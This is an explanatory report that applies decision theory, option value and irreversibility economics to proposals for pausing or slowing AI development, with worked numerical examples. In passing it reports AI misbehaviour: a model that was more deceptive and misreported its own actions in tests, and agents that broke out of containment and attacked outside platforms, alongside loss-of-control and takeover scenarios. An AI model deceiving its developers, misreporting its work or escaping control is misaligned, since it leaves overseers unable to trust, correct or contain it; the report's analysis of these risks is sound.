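# When waiting for better information is the best choice, and whether AI alignment is such a case

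## The choice between acting now and waiting

Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, often starts with a fixed set of acts from which someone must choose one. In practice, people and firms can often choose when to act too. A firm can build a factory this year or next, and a patient can have an operation today or ask for another scan. Waiting is then another option with its own expected value. That value is sometimes the highest available, but at other times waiting only wastes time.

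Economists worked out much of the theory of delay in the 1970s, for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as clearing a forest for farmland. Statisticians and philosophers had already proved a more general result about why it helps to learn before choosing. Both bodies of work bear on the current dispute over whether the companies that build the most capable AI systems should hold back until they know better how to make those systems safe.

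### What could wait in AI

In this report, *the step* is the action that someone may take now or put off. In AI, it is usually the training or release of a system more capable than its predecessors. Much of the danger depends on *alignment*, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Journalists often define the word more broadly. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* describes alignment as the system doing what is best for humans, and Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* similarly refers to human interests and values. The narrower definition is easier to work with because a developer can at least try to compare what it intended a system to do with what the system did. It doesn't cover whether the developer's goals were good, which is a separate worry that better alignment research would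 not settle.

A developer can delay building a model, or build it and delay its release. In 2026 OpenAI paused training of its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, for a little over two weeks, and The Indian Express reported in September that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold. Later that month OpenAI abandoned the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor and had not always reported its own actions accurately, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

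Delaying a model's development and delaying its release protect against different things. An unreleased model cannot do harm through its customers, but its developer may still use it. The OpenAI agents that broke out of containment in the summer of 2026 and attacked outside platforms were being tested at the time. Still, it is easier to ask a company to delay only the release. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, thought research was unlikely to slow but said companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

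When a legislature delays regulation to wait for better information, AI developers carry on in the meantime. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. He points out that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Someone who wants developers to wait may for the same reason want legislators to hurry, so "wait for more evidence" means little unless it specifies who should wait and what they should delay.

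In this report, a *pause* stops the growth of AI capability for a time, and a *slowdown* lowers its rate. An open letter in 2023 called for a pause, asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The calls of September 2026 were for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Under a slowdown, the steps in capability still happen, but later.

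### A worked example

Suppose a step has a 0.7 probability of gaining 100 and a 0.3 probability of losing 150. Not taking it is worth 0. The step is irreversible, and nobody else can take it first. These numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic and are not estimates about AI.

Acting now has an expected value of

0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150 = 70 − 45 = 25.

Since 25 is more than 0, someone who had to decide today, once and for all, should take the step.

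The chooser can instead wait one period, but everything that happens a period later is worth only 0.9 of what it would be worth today. If the chooser learns nothing in the meantime, the gamble is unchanged, and waiting is worth 0.9 × 25 = 22.5, which is 2.5 less than acting now.

At the other extreme, suppose that the chooser finds out for certain how the step would go. In the good case the chooser takes it and in the bad case leaves it alone:

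0.9 × (0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0) = 63.

Waiting has more than doubled the value of the decision, and yet the step is exactly as dangerous as before. The probability that it is a bad one is still 0.3. The whole improvement comes from being able to decline. (In AI a delay might also bring the 0.3 down, if researchers use the time to make systems safer. That would be a further benefit, and the example leaves it out.)

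Waiting may not bring certainty. Suppose instead that it brings a signal that is favourable with probability 0.8 if the step is good, and unfavourable with probability 0.8 if the step is bad.

| Signal | Step is good | Step is bad | Expected value if the chooser acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 56 − 9 = 47 |
| Unfavourable | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 14 − 36 = −22 |

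The last column already accounts for how likely each signal is. The sensible policy is to act on a favourable signal and hold back on an unfavourable one, which gives 47 + 0 = 47, or 42.3 after the loss from delay. This policy passes up a good step 14 percent of the time and takes a bad one 6 percent of the time, but it still beats acting now by 17.3.

How good does the signal have to be? Write *q* for the probability that it is right. Acting only on a favourable signal is worth 70*q* − 45(1 − *q*), or 115*q* − 45, before the price of delay. Waiting wins when

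0.9 × (115*q* − 45) > 25,

which means when *q* is above about 0.63. That is a low bar, not far above a coin toss, and it is low because the bad outcome is both fairly likely and large.

When *q* is under about 0.61, just below that bar, the chooser would take the step even after an unfavourable signal, because the odds still favour it. A bad signal that is right 60 percent of the time would make a reasonable person more worried, but it cannot change what the chooser does, so waiting for it is worth 22.5, the same as waiting and learning nothing.

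The example contains the two quantities that the theory of delay uses most. The *value of information* is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if the chooser learns something first. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* describes it as the benefit of seeing how an uncertainty comes out before choosing. Ignoring any loss from delay, certainty is worth 70 − 25 = 45 in the example, and the 80 percent signal is worth 47 − 25 = 22. These are also the most that a chooser who cares only about expected value should pay for the information. The maximum for someone who dislikes risk has to be calculated differently.

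*Option value* is the value of keeping a choice open so that later information can be used. It overlaps a good deal with the value of information, which applies to any learning before a choice, including from a test that someone could run this afternoon. Option value matters when learning takes time and the choice has to stay open until the information arrives. One of several measures economists use is *quasi-option value*, which the OECD's environmental policy guide *Quasi-option value* defines as the amount by which waiting beats the best choice that commits the chooser today. With the 80 percent signal, that amount is 42.3 − 25 = 17.3.

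### Why free information does not hurt a lone chooser

The 80 percent signal raised the expected value of the decision from 25 to 47, before subtracting any loss from delay, and the 60 percent signal left it unchanged. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision for someone who maximises expected utility. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked ten years earlier why a gambler with two probabilities for the same horse winning a race, one calculated from a little evidence and one from a lot, should prefer to bet on the second.

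Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, goes through Good's proof line by line, and the table above is enough to show how it works. Without the signal, the chooser has to pick one act to cover both of its possible readings. Taking the step is worth 47 − 22 = 25 and leaving it is worth 0, so the best available is 25. With the signal, the chooser picks the best act for each reading separately: 47 for the favourable one, 0 for the unfavourable one, 47 in all. Picking separately can never do worse, since it is always possible to pick the same act both times. In symbols, if *f*(*j*, *k*) is what act *j* contributes when the result of the experiment is *k*, then

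Σₖ maxⱼ *f*(*j*, *k*) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ *f*(*j*, *k*).

The two sides are equal when some one act is best whatever the result, as with the 60 percent signal.

The idea predates Good. Ramsey (1990) gives a version of it in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a note he wrote in the 1920s that was published long after his death, and Torsell finds another in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, later extended the idea to uncertain evidence, which makes a claim more probable without settling it, as most evidence about a new technology does.

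The theorem depends on conditions that Skyrms sets out in *The Value of Knowledge*. Gathering the information must not spoil the available options. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry for a crucial moment, but he uses it up by lighting it beforehand to check that it is dry. The chooser must also expect to handle the information sensibly. Skyrms imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to insert a worm into his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever the experiment shows, and a compulsive loser who draws the right conclusion and then picks the worst act. Neither has any reason to run the experiment. A company that expected to ship its product whatever the safety tests found would have similarly little reason to run them.

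*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives odder exceptions. In one, a reader prefers a crime novel to a biography but could first read a summary of the novel's plot. The summary is free and accurate, but it ruins the novel. The usual reply, which Wheeler calls a piece of lore, is that learning has a hidden drawback in such cases. That seems right here, since the summary spoils the suspense. The reply is harder to apply to another of the paper's cases, in which you may look out of the window before taking one of two boxes. A reliable predictor has put $1 in the black box if she expected you to look, and $2 in the white box if she did not. You think the two predictions equally likely. Without looking, you take the white box and expect $1. If you look, you conclude that she foresaw it and take the black box, but beforehand that plan is worth only 50 cents. Looking does no harm in itself, and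 the plan to look is worse only because the predictor has already acted on a guess about whether you would.

The theorem implies that waiting is better than acting now, however attractive the step looks today, if four conditions hold: delay loses nothing, it brings information that could change the decision, the chooser will be able and willing to use that information, and nobody else reacts. Anyone arguing against waiting has to deny at least one of these. They can argue that delay causes a loss, or that the information will not come, or will come too late or to someone who cannot use it. They can also argue that other people may take the step first or change their behaviour on seeing someone hesitate. Confidence that the step is good is not by itself a reason to act now. It lowers the value of the information, so a smaller loss from delay is enough to justify acting, but there still has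 to be a loss.

### Questions to ask before waiting

The conditions for waiting come down to five questions. The order matters, because a clear answer early on can make the later questions idle.

1. Can the step be undone? In the example it cannot. If the chooser could reverse it cheaply, acting now would not use up the later choice, and there would be less reason to pay for a delay. Delay can do lasting damage too. While governments postpone decisions on climate change, as the OECD chapter points out, the warming goes on and so does its damage.

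2. Does waiting teach? If the ignorance is of a kind that time will not cure, there is nothing to gain from delay. Some information comes only from taking the step. Amodei thought that slowing AI made little sense in 2023 for roughly this reason: the models of the day were too weak to show the problems that researchers would have needed to study.

3. Do forecasts improve as the event comes nearer? Hosiasson wrote about a photographer deciding whether to travel to a country town on Sunday, when the pictures will come out only in fine weather. A photographer who can put off the decision until Sunday morning does not need to do any research. Being closer to the event is enough. Whether anything similar is true of advanced AI is much less obvious than it is for the weather.

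4. What does delay cost? The example packs the whole answer into the factor of 0.9. In practice it covers the benefits forgone and the harms suffered in the meantime, and people disagree about both. In AI the benefits could include cures for diseases that are killing people now.

5. Will others wait? The example has only one chooser. If a rival takes the same step next week, the one who waited may share in the loss of 150 without ever having had the choice to decline it.

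## Whether the step, or the delay, can be undone

Economists worked out how irreversibility affects timing by studying whether to develop wild land. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions under Uncertainty* showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which compares expected benefits with expected costs, makes development look better than it is when the land can't be restored and people will know more later about what it was worth.

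Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the simplest form of the model. In each of two periods, a planner chooses whether to keep a piece of land wild or develop it. Land developed in the first period stays developed in the second. The second-period benefits depend on an unknown, θ, such as whether a plant that grows there is medically useful. The planner learns θ just before the second period starts.

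Write B₁(1) and B₁(0) for the first-period benefits of developing and preserving, and B₂(1, θ) and B₂(0, θ) for the benefits of having developed or wild land in the second. Developing now is worth

B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)],

where E means the expected value. Preserving now is worth

B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}],

because the planner can pick the better use after learning θ. A planner who forgot about the learning would put max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]} in place of the last term, which amounts to settling tomorrow's choice today on average figures. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts did this, himself included. The mistake can only undervalue preservation, for the same reason that free information never hurts in Good's theorem. The size of the mistake is the *quasi-option value*:

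E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}] − max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]} ≥ 0.

The prospect of learning more later tends to make an irreversible step less attractive today. This is called the *irreversibility effect*, and in this model it applies even to a planner who is indifferent to risk. Developing the land may still be the better choice if the first-period benefits outweigh the quasi-option value.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck studied a similar problem for firms in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm that could build a factory holds something like a call option, which is the right to buy an asset, such as a share, at a set price. Building uses up that right, so the project has to be worth more than its cost to justify building now. Their option value is what the firm gains from being able to invest now or later, rather than only now or never.

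Fisher argued that the two option values were equivalent. Mensink and Requate showed in 2005 that they are not, and Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, works out exactly how they are related. The running example, in which the step has a 0.7 probability of gaining 100 and a 0.3 probability of losing 150, makes the difference easy to see. With the 80 percent signal, waiting is worth 42.3. Waiting without learning anything is worth 22.5, so the quasi-option value is 42.3 − 22.5 = 19.8. A now-or-never choice is worth 25, so Dixit and Pindyck's option value is 42.3 − 25 = 17.3. The gap of 2.5 is what delay costs when it teaches nothing. (The OECD's definition of quasi-option value, which also gives 17.3, is in effect Dixit and Pindyck's measure.)

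Both measures lead to the same decision. The chooser should wait if the quasi-option value is greater than the loss from a delay that brings no new information, and here it is 19.8 against a loss of 2.5. Dixit and Pindyck's measure already subtracts that loss, so the chooser should wait whenever the measure is positive. Traeger considers their measure more convenient as a rule, but finds quasi-option value more informative because it separates the value of learning from the loss due to delay.

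### If a bad step can be reversed

Now suppose that the chooser can reverse a bad step after one period. Taking the step reveals whether it was bad, and by then a bad one has cost *L* instead of 150, including the expense of undoing it. Acting now is worth 70 − 0.3*L*. Waiting for perfect information is still worth 63, since a chooser with perfect information never takes a bad step. Acting now is therefore better when

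70 − 0.3*L* > 63,

which means when *L* is below about 23.

That limit is fairly strict. A mistake that loses 40 before anyone can correct it is much less serious than a permanent loss of 150, but waiting for perfect information would still be better, by 63 to 58.

Perfect information is rarely available, though. With the 80 percent signal, acting now is better as long as *L* is below about 80. If *L* is below about 58, the signal is useless, because the chooser would take the step even after an unfavourable signal. So the less reliable the information that waiting will bring, the more damage a chooser should risk by trying the step and reversing it if necessary. The economist Joshua Gans has also modelled reversible and irreversible adoption of AI.

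### When the irreversibility effect fails

In the wild-land model, the choice is all or nothing, and land developed today is worth the same tomorrow as land developed tomorrow. In many real decisions, however, people choose how much to do, and what they do today adds directly to tomorrow's harm.

Larry Epstein gave a more general condition in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980), which Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, restate. Let *c* be how much of the step the chooser takes today, and let *π* be the probabilities that the chooser will assign tomorrow to the possible levels of harm. Write *j*(*c*, *π*) for the best expected value that the chooser can get tomorrow, given both. The slope

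*j*_c(*c*, *π*) = ∂*j*/∂*c*

is how much a little more of the step today adds to tomorrow's value, and it is negative if more of the step does harm. The prospect of better information always reduces the best *c* if and only if *j*_c is concave in *π*, and always increases it if and only if *j*_c is convex.

Better information spreads the chooser's possible future beliefs further apart, towards certainty one way or the other, but their average is still today's belief. Spreading out the inputs of a concave function around the same average lowers its average output. So if the slope is concave, the prospect of learning makes an extra bit of the step look worse on average, and the chooser should take less of it.

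The wild-land model passes this test. Once the planner has developed the land, no choice remains, so tomorrow's expected value is a straight line in the planner's beliefs. If the planner has preserved it, tomorrow's value is the higher of two straight lines, which is convex. Tomorrow's value after development minus its value after preservation is therefore concave, so the prospect of learning favours preservation.

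Alistair Ulph and David Ulph, in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (1997), found that the irreversibility effect did not always hold even in a textbook model of global warming. In some situations, the prospect of learning more justified higher emissions today. Carbon dioxide emitted now adds to later damage whatever anyone decides later, but it does not remove the option of cutting emissions. The irreversibility in such models is that emissions cannot fall below zero, and Gollier and colleagues doubt that people would ever want them to. A society that expects to know more soon also has a reason to put off expensive cuts until it knows how large they need to be.

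Whether that reason is the stronger one depends partly on people's attitude to risk. Gollier and colleagues model a good that may turn out to be toxic, with damage proportional to the total amount consumed over time. People who expect better information expect to manage the danger better, so they feel richer and consume more today. But they also expect to react more strongly to what they learn, which makes their future less certain, and cautious people prepare for that by consuming less now.

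For small risks, and for risks with only two possible outcomes, caution wins if *prudence* is more than twice risk aversion. Prudence measures how strongly someone wants to save against an uncertain future. For a utility function *v*, the condition is

P > 2A, where P = −*v*‴/*v*″ and A = −*v*″/*v*′.

With the utility functions that economists use most, this means relative risk aversion has to be below 1. Econometric estimates range from 0.1 to 100, so nobody can be very confident that the condition holds. At exactly 1, where utility is logarithmic, the two effects cancel. Gollier and colleagues suggest that this may be why learning made little difference in several well-known climate models, which used logarithmic utility and had no irreversibility constraint.

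When the condition holds, irreversibility strengthens the case for caution. In one simulation with relative risk aversion of 0.5, people expect information that will move their belief from 50 percent to either 70 or 30 percent. Expecting this information lowers today's consumption from 10 to 4, or to less than 2 if the build-up is irreversible. In another simulation, with relative risk aversion of 2, the two effects oppose each other, and better information sometimes lowers consumption and sometimes raises it.

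This makes the irreversibility effect a stronger argument for holding back a particular AI system than for a general slowdown. Releasing a model that nobody could recall is much like developing wild land. The speed at which companies add capability is closer to emissions, because it is a matter of degree and its effects build up. A slowdown may still be right, but irreversibility alone doesn't prove it.

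### Delay can close options too

The economist Charles Kolstad pointed out in 1996 that prevention can also be irreversible. A society that spends heavily on pollution control and then learns that the damage is low cannot quickly get its money back. When he included this in a climate model, precautionary policies were no longer best.

Michael Aird (2023), in *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, treats the reversibility of both action and delay as a matter of degree. No one can change the fact that they acted, so an action's reversibility depends on how much of its effect would remain if the people responsible came to regret it and changed course.

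One of Aird's examples is a campaign to bring an issue to politicians' attention. If the campaigners later decide this was a mistake, they can stop, and other business may push the issue off the agenda. Or the politicians might have noticed the issue anyway a few years later, in which case the campaign's effect shrinks with time. The campaigners could also go back to the people they persuaded and explain why they changed their minds. Aird expects deliberate reversal to matter less than this natural fading, because the examples of reversal he could think of seemed either hard to do on a large scale or slightly disreputable.

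Delay also has lasting effects. Each postponement usually makes a good action a little less beneficial, and sometimes nothing like the original action remains possible. Aird says that delay can be better only if the chooser expects either to know more later or the action to become more beneficial. When neither is likely and the action looks good, the chooser should act now. Sometimes the chooser can take a middle course and try a smaller version that is easier to reverse.

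The running example can include both kinds of reversibility. Let *r* be the chance that someone can undo a bad step before it does harm, and let *s* be the chance that someone can lift a halt when the step turns out to be good. Acting now is worth 25 + 45*r*, because undoing bad steps saves up to 45 in expected losses. Waiting for perfect information is worth 63*s*. Waiting is better when

63*s* > 25 + 45*r*.

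| Chance of undoing a bad step (*r*) | Waiting is better if the chance of lifting the halt (*s*) is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.97 |
| Above 0.84 | No value is high enough |

If nobody can undo a bad step, waiting is better even when the halt is slightly more likely than not to be permanent. But this assumes a 0.3 probability of the bad outcome. If the probability is 0.1, acting now is worth 75 + 15*r* and waiting is worth 81*s*. When *r* is zero, waiting is better only if the chance of lifting the halt is above about 93 percent. So someone who thinks the step is fairly safe has good reason to worry about even a small risk of a permanent halt.

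So the theory gives no inherent reason to prefer inaction. If two courses look equally good today, the expected gain from switching later is the same whichever comes first, so it is better to start with the one that is easier to leave.

### Whether anyone could undo the effects of AI

Some decisions about AI are easier to reverse than others. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it in an afternoon, but if it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), it cannot recall the copies other people have made.

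The argument for delay is mostly about systems that people could no longer control. The technology investor Geoff Ralston writes in *Stop!* (2026) that "if we lose control, we may never recover it". He argues that such systems could copy themselves thousands or millions of times and act too fast for people to respond. He compares humanity's position after losing control to that of chimpanzees, who cannot take the planet back from us. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), estimates a chance of about 50 percent that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI, leaving nobody to reverse the outcome.

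People might also lose the chance to correct course even if no AI system resists them. A commentary from the National University of Singapore describes capabilities growing so fast that people can no longer understand, evaluate or redirect what they are building.

The worst of these outcomes would almost certainly be permanent, though how likely they are is a separate question. Many AI failures are much easier to repair. People have recovered from the incidents so far, including those in which models got around their controls and attacked outside systems. These recoveries are only weak evidence about more capable systems, because they depended on people still being able to contain the models. In the example's terms, *r* may be high for today's models and fall as models improve, and a developer might not notice the change until a recall failed.

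One objection to the argument from irreversibility is that it would also justify delaying beneficial changes. Large changes are generally harder to undo than small ones, so a rule of delaying irreversible changes is much like a rule of delaying large ones. People who followed it in the eighteenth century would have put off the industrial revolution, and later generations would have put off a good deal of social and moral progress.

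There are two answers to this. The first is that we know only in hindsight that industrialisation went well overall, and caution may still have been the right attitude at the time. The second, which I think is stronger, is that people then could not have made much use of a delay, because they had little way of studying an industrial society without building one. AI researchers can study existing systems while they delay the next one.

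The running example supports this second answer, since waiting without learning is worse than acting now even though the step is irreversible. Arrow and Fisher's argument depends on information as well as irreversibility, so it never implied that people should delay every large change. Anyone who applies it to AI has to show that a delay would produce knowledge people could use.

### Whether a halt would become permanent

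The AI researcher Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a halt to AI development would be unlikely to last for an extremely long time, because people won't forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. She compares those who worry about such a long halt to a person on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. She suggests that they treat the present generation as far more capable of acting than later ones. She also thinks that stopping AI too much would do tiny damage compared with stopping it too little.

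Later the same month, the pseudonymous wolajacy (2026) argued the opposite in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In wolajacy's view, Moore's law (the long-run improvement in computer chips) and a rapid rise in investment drive AI progress. Because investment depends on momentum and the mood of the markets, a pause would probably scare investors away, and restarting would be difficult. For wolajacy, never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

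The point about investors is plausible, but it explains a long delay better than a permanent one. If Moore's law keeps working, the computing power that investors stopped paying for becomes cheaper to rebuild. A long delay could still do great harm, but it would leave open the option of resuming development. Grace's argument also has a weakness, because people may want to restart and still be unable to. *Deconfusing pauses* describes a global moratorium, possibly a permanent one, that would need much stronger enforcement than present international law allows, over private companies as well as states. An institution with that much power might be hard to dismantle even after most people wanted AI development to resume.

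How easily a halt can be undone therefore depends a lot on its design. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Irving defends a pause by a single company that would resume training if others did not follow its example. The company would move its capability researchers to alignment and product work instead of firing them, so it would still have the people it needed to restart.

A halt proposed in October 2026 would be much harder to undo. More than two dozen researchers suggested that manufacturers stop making chips that can train new frontier models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. One of them, the philosopher Wesley Holliday, described the result to Nautilus, in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, as a "temporary but durable" stop of perhaps ten years. Anyone who wanted to end it early would have to start making training chips again. This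 would make the halt less vulnerable to a change of mood, but more harmful if it turned out to be a mistake.

Clear conditions for ending a pause would make it easier to undo. The NUS commentary criticizes Anthropic's call for a pause for lacking such conditions and for leaving the pause's purpose unclear. The problem dates back to at least 2023, when participants in a debate could not even agree on what they meant by a pause, according to the summary *Pause For Thought*. A pause that ends on a set date, or when developers pass a stated test, is less likely to continue after the reasons for it are gone. A set date is the safer way to keep a pause from becoming permanent, because developers might never pass the test.

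### Waiting to regulate

Option value can also be an argument for leaving AI companies alone. In *The Value of Waiting* (2025), Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that legislators hold a real option because they can pass a law now or keep their authority in reserve until they understand the problem better. A law written too early may target the wrong thing. More than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents already bear on AI, along with consumer protection law, product recalls and the courts. Rinehart thinks detecting existential risks matters more than preventing them.

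The Rio Declaration on the environment takes nearly the opposite position. It holds that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective prevention. Both positions assume that the future is uncertain, but they differ over which would be harder to undo, a bad rule or the harm that a rule might have prevented.

Rinehart's advice is reasonable for many uses of AI. If hiring software discriminates, courts can order compensation and the company can change the software, while a badly written statute may stay in force for decades. Even after a repeal, companies can't recover the money they spent complying with it.

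The advice is much weaker for systems that could escape control. Detecting a problem helps only if someone can still stop it, and in the example that works only when the loss before reversal is small. Legislators who wait may also lose the chance to prevent the irreversible step, because developers can take it while the legislators are still learning. Legislators can't safely assume that companies will hold back voluntarily, either. In *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty*, Gollier and Treich (2003) explain why precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy.

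Legislators can make their mistakes easier to reverse by passing laws that expire. For example, a law requiring approval for the most capable AI systems could lapse after two years unless they renewed it. That would limit the damage from a bad rule, and legislators could use the two years to find out whether the rule was needed.

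## Whether information comes with time or only from acting

Arrow and Fisher argued for leaving wild land alone on the assumption that the planner would find out what the land was worth whether or not anyone developed it. In 1984 the economist A. M. Freeman considered a different case, in which the planner learns only by developing at least some of the land, so waiting keeps the choice open but doesn't make it better informed.

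Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled*, replied that Freeman was partly confusing quasi-option value with the net benefit of preservation. He had doubted that quasi-option value is always positive, but he had calculated the net benefit, which can be negative. They agreed with him that the case for some development is stronger if the planner can learn only by developing.

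They called the two cases independent and dependent learning. Plainer names are *learning by waiting*, where information arrives over time whether or not anyone takes the step, and *learning by doing*, where at least some of the information arrives only from taking the step.

Whether information comes with time or only from acting is a question of fact. An oil company can't tell whether there is enough oil off the California coast without drilling exploratory wells. But Fisher and Hanemann thought that most disputes over wild land were about what development would destroy, such as a plant with medicinal uses, and biologists can study a plant without anyone clearing the land. They also pointed out that this research takes money and planning. The name "learning by waiting" is therefore slightly misleading, because people learn very little during a delay if nobody funds the research.

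If only the step teaches, it matters how much of the step the chooser has to take. In the running example, with its 0.7 probability of gaining 100 and 0.3 probability of losing 150, suppose that waiting teaches nothing. A trial that commits a fraction *f* of the step, however, reveals for certain how the rest would go. The trial is irreversible and brings the same fraction of the gain or loss. It is worth

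25*f* + 63(1 − *f*) = 63 − 38*f*.

A trial of 5 percent of the step is worth about 61, and even a trial of half the step is worth 44, while taking the whole step at once is worth 25. So when you can't learn by waiting, the usual answer is to start small.

This works only if a small trial can do little damage. If the 5 percent trial could cause the whole loss of 150, it would be worth about 18, less than taking the whole step immediately, because the chooser would run all of the risk while postponing most of the gain.

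Several economists recommend trials for AI. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a firm that can pay for a limited pilot before deciding whether to deploy AI fully. The pilot builds know-how that the firm would not get by waiting. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator first choose between immediate release and a restricted trial, then use any trial results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, published by Project Syndicate, Joshua Gans prefers small-scale experiments to a pause. This is good advice for a hiring tool or a tutoring program, but it is harder to apply to a system that might escape its developer's control, because a single copy could cause the whole loss.

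### If time alone reveals the danger

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which every sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a constant rate λ, no matter how many sectors have switched. Each sector using the new technology at that point is unable to switch back with probability η.

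Society learns from the absence of bad news. If *m* is the current probability that a disaster is coming, then as long as nothing happens it falls at the rate

d*m*/d*t* = −λ*m*(1 − *m*).

In their numerical example, *m* starts at 20 percent and λ is 5 percent a year. *m* falls to about 8 percent after 20 uneventful years and about 3 percent after 40.

Write *N* and *O* for the quality of the new and old technologies, g_N and g_O for their growth rates, and ρ for the rate at which society discounts the future. In a given sector, α measures how well the new technology suits the work and δ measures the damage it would do after a disaster. The sector should switch when

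α*N* − *O* > *m*λη [ *O*/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)*N*/(ρ − g_N) ].

The left side is what the sector gains now by switching. The right side is the chance per unit of time that a disaster arrives and traps the sector, multiplied by the resulting loss. As *m* falls and *N* grows relative to *O*, more sectors pass the test, starting with the least dangerous. The best path is therefore gradual and usually speeds up once society is fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

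Acemoglu and Lensman's most surprising result is that faster growth in a technology can justify adopting it more slowly. Damage in their model grows with the technology's capability, so the present value of permanent damage is its initial annual amount divided by ρ − g_N, the discount rate minus the technology's growth rate. At a discount rate of 4 percent, permanent damage that starts at 1 a year has a present value of about 71 if it grows at 2.6 percent and 500 if it grows at 3.8 percent. Faster growth also makes a short delay matter less, because more of the technology's value lies in the distant future.

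In their example, the old technology grows at 2 percent, damage is between one and five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors cannot switch back. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 percent, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8 percent. But by the same formula, the faster technology enters its first sectors after about 9 years, compared with 18 for the slower one, and falls behind only after about 22 years.

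The result depends on the damage being large and growing with capability. Faster growth speeds up adoption in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output. The working-paper version of *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) shows that the same is true if damage stays fixed as the technology improves. Acemoglu and Lensman think growing damage describes AI better, which seems right for cyberattacks and disinformation. The figures of 40 and 60 years are less reliable. The 60-year figure depends heavily on how close 3.8 percent is to the discount rate, and the model does not work for growth above the discount rate.

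A more serious limitation is the assumption that disasters arrive at the same rate however little anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend it as a simplification, because people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. But a year without a disaster is reassuring only if one could have happened. A year without a catastrophe from today's models is some evidence about those models, but much weaker evidence about a more capable system that nobody has built.

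### If only adoption teaches

Gans addresses this assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). He calls Acemoglu and Lensman's kind of learning "lab learning" and compares it with learning that requires real-world use.

His model has two periods. A regulator chooses how much AI to adopt in the first, as a fraction *x* of full adoption, and can change that fraction in the second. Full adoption brings a benefit *b* in each period. If AI is harmful, it also does damage *d* in each period, and *d* is greater than *b*, so a regulator who knew about the harm would not adopt. The probability of harm is *m*, and the discount factor is *D*, so a payoff of 1 in the second period is worth *D* in the first.

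If *b* = 1, *d* = 4, *m* = 0.2 and *D* = 0.9, full adoption has an expected value of *b* − *md* = 0.2 in each period. If the regulator can never learn anything, the best policy is to adopt fully from the start, which is worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.38.

Suppose now that the regulator can learn only from adoption. If AI is harmful, the harm shows up in the first period with probability *x*, the level of adoption, so wider use makes the regulator more likely to notice it. There are no false alarms. If no harm appears, the regulator's estimate of the probability that AI is harmful falls from *m* to *m*(1 − *x*)/(1 − *mx*). With half adoption, for example, an estimate of 0.2 falls to about 0.11.

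If the regulator can reverse adoption, the expected value is

*x*(*b* − *md*) + *D*[(*b* − *md*) + *mx*(*d* − *b*)].

The last term is the value of learning. With probability *mx* the harm exists and shows up, and by withdrawing AI the regulator avoids a net loss of *d* − *b*. With the numbers above, the whole expression is 0.18 + 0.74*x*. This increases with *x*, so the regulator should adopt fully at once (*x* = 1), for a value of 0.92.

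Even a regulator who expects AI to do net harm may want to adopt it, just to find out. Full adoption has a negative expected value within a single period whenever *m* is above 0.25. But if adoption is reversible, the regulator should still adopt as long as *m* is below

(1 + *D*)*b* / (*d* + *Db*),

which is about 0.39.

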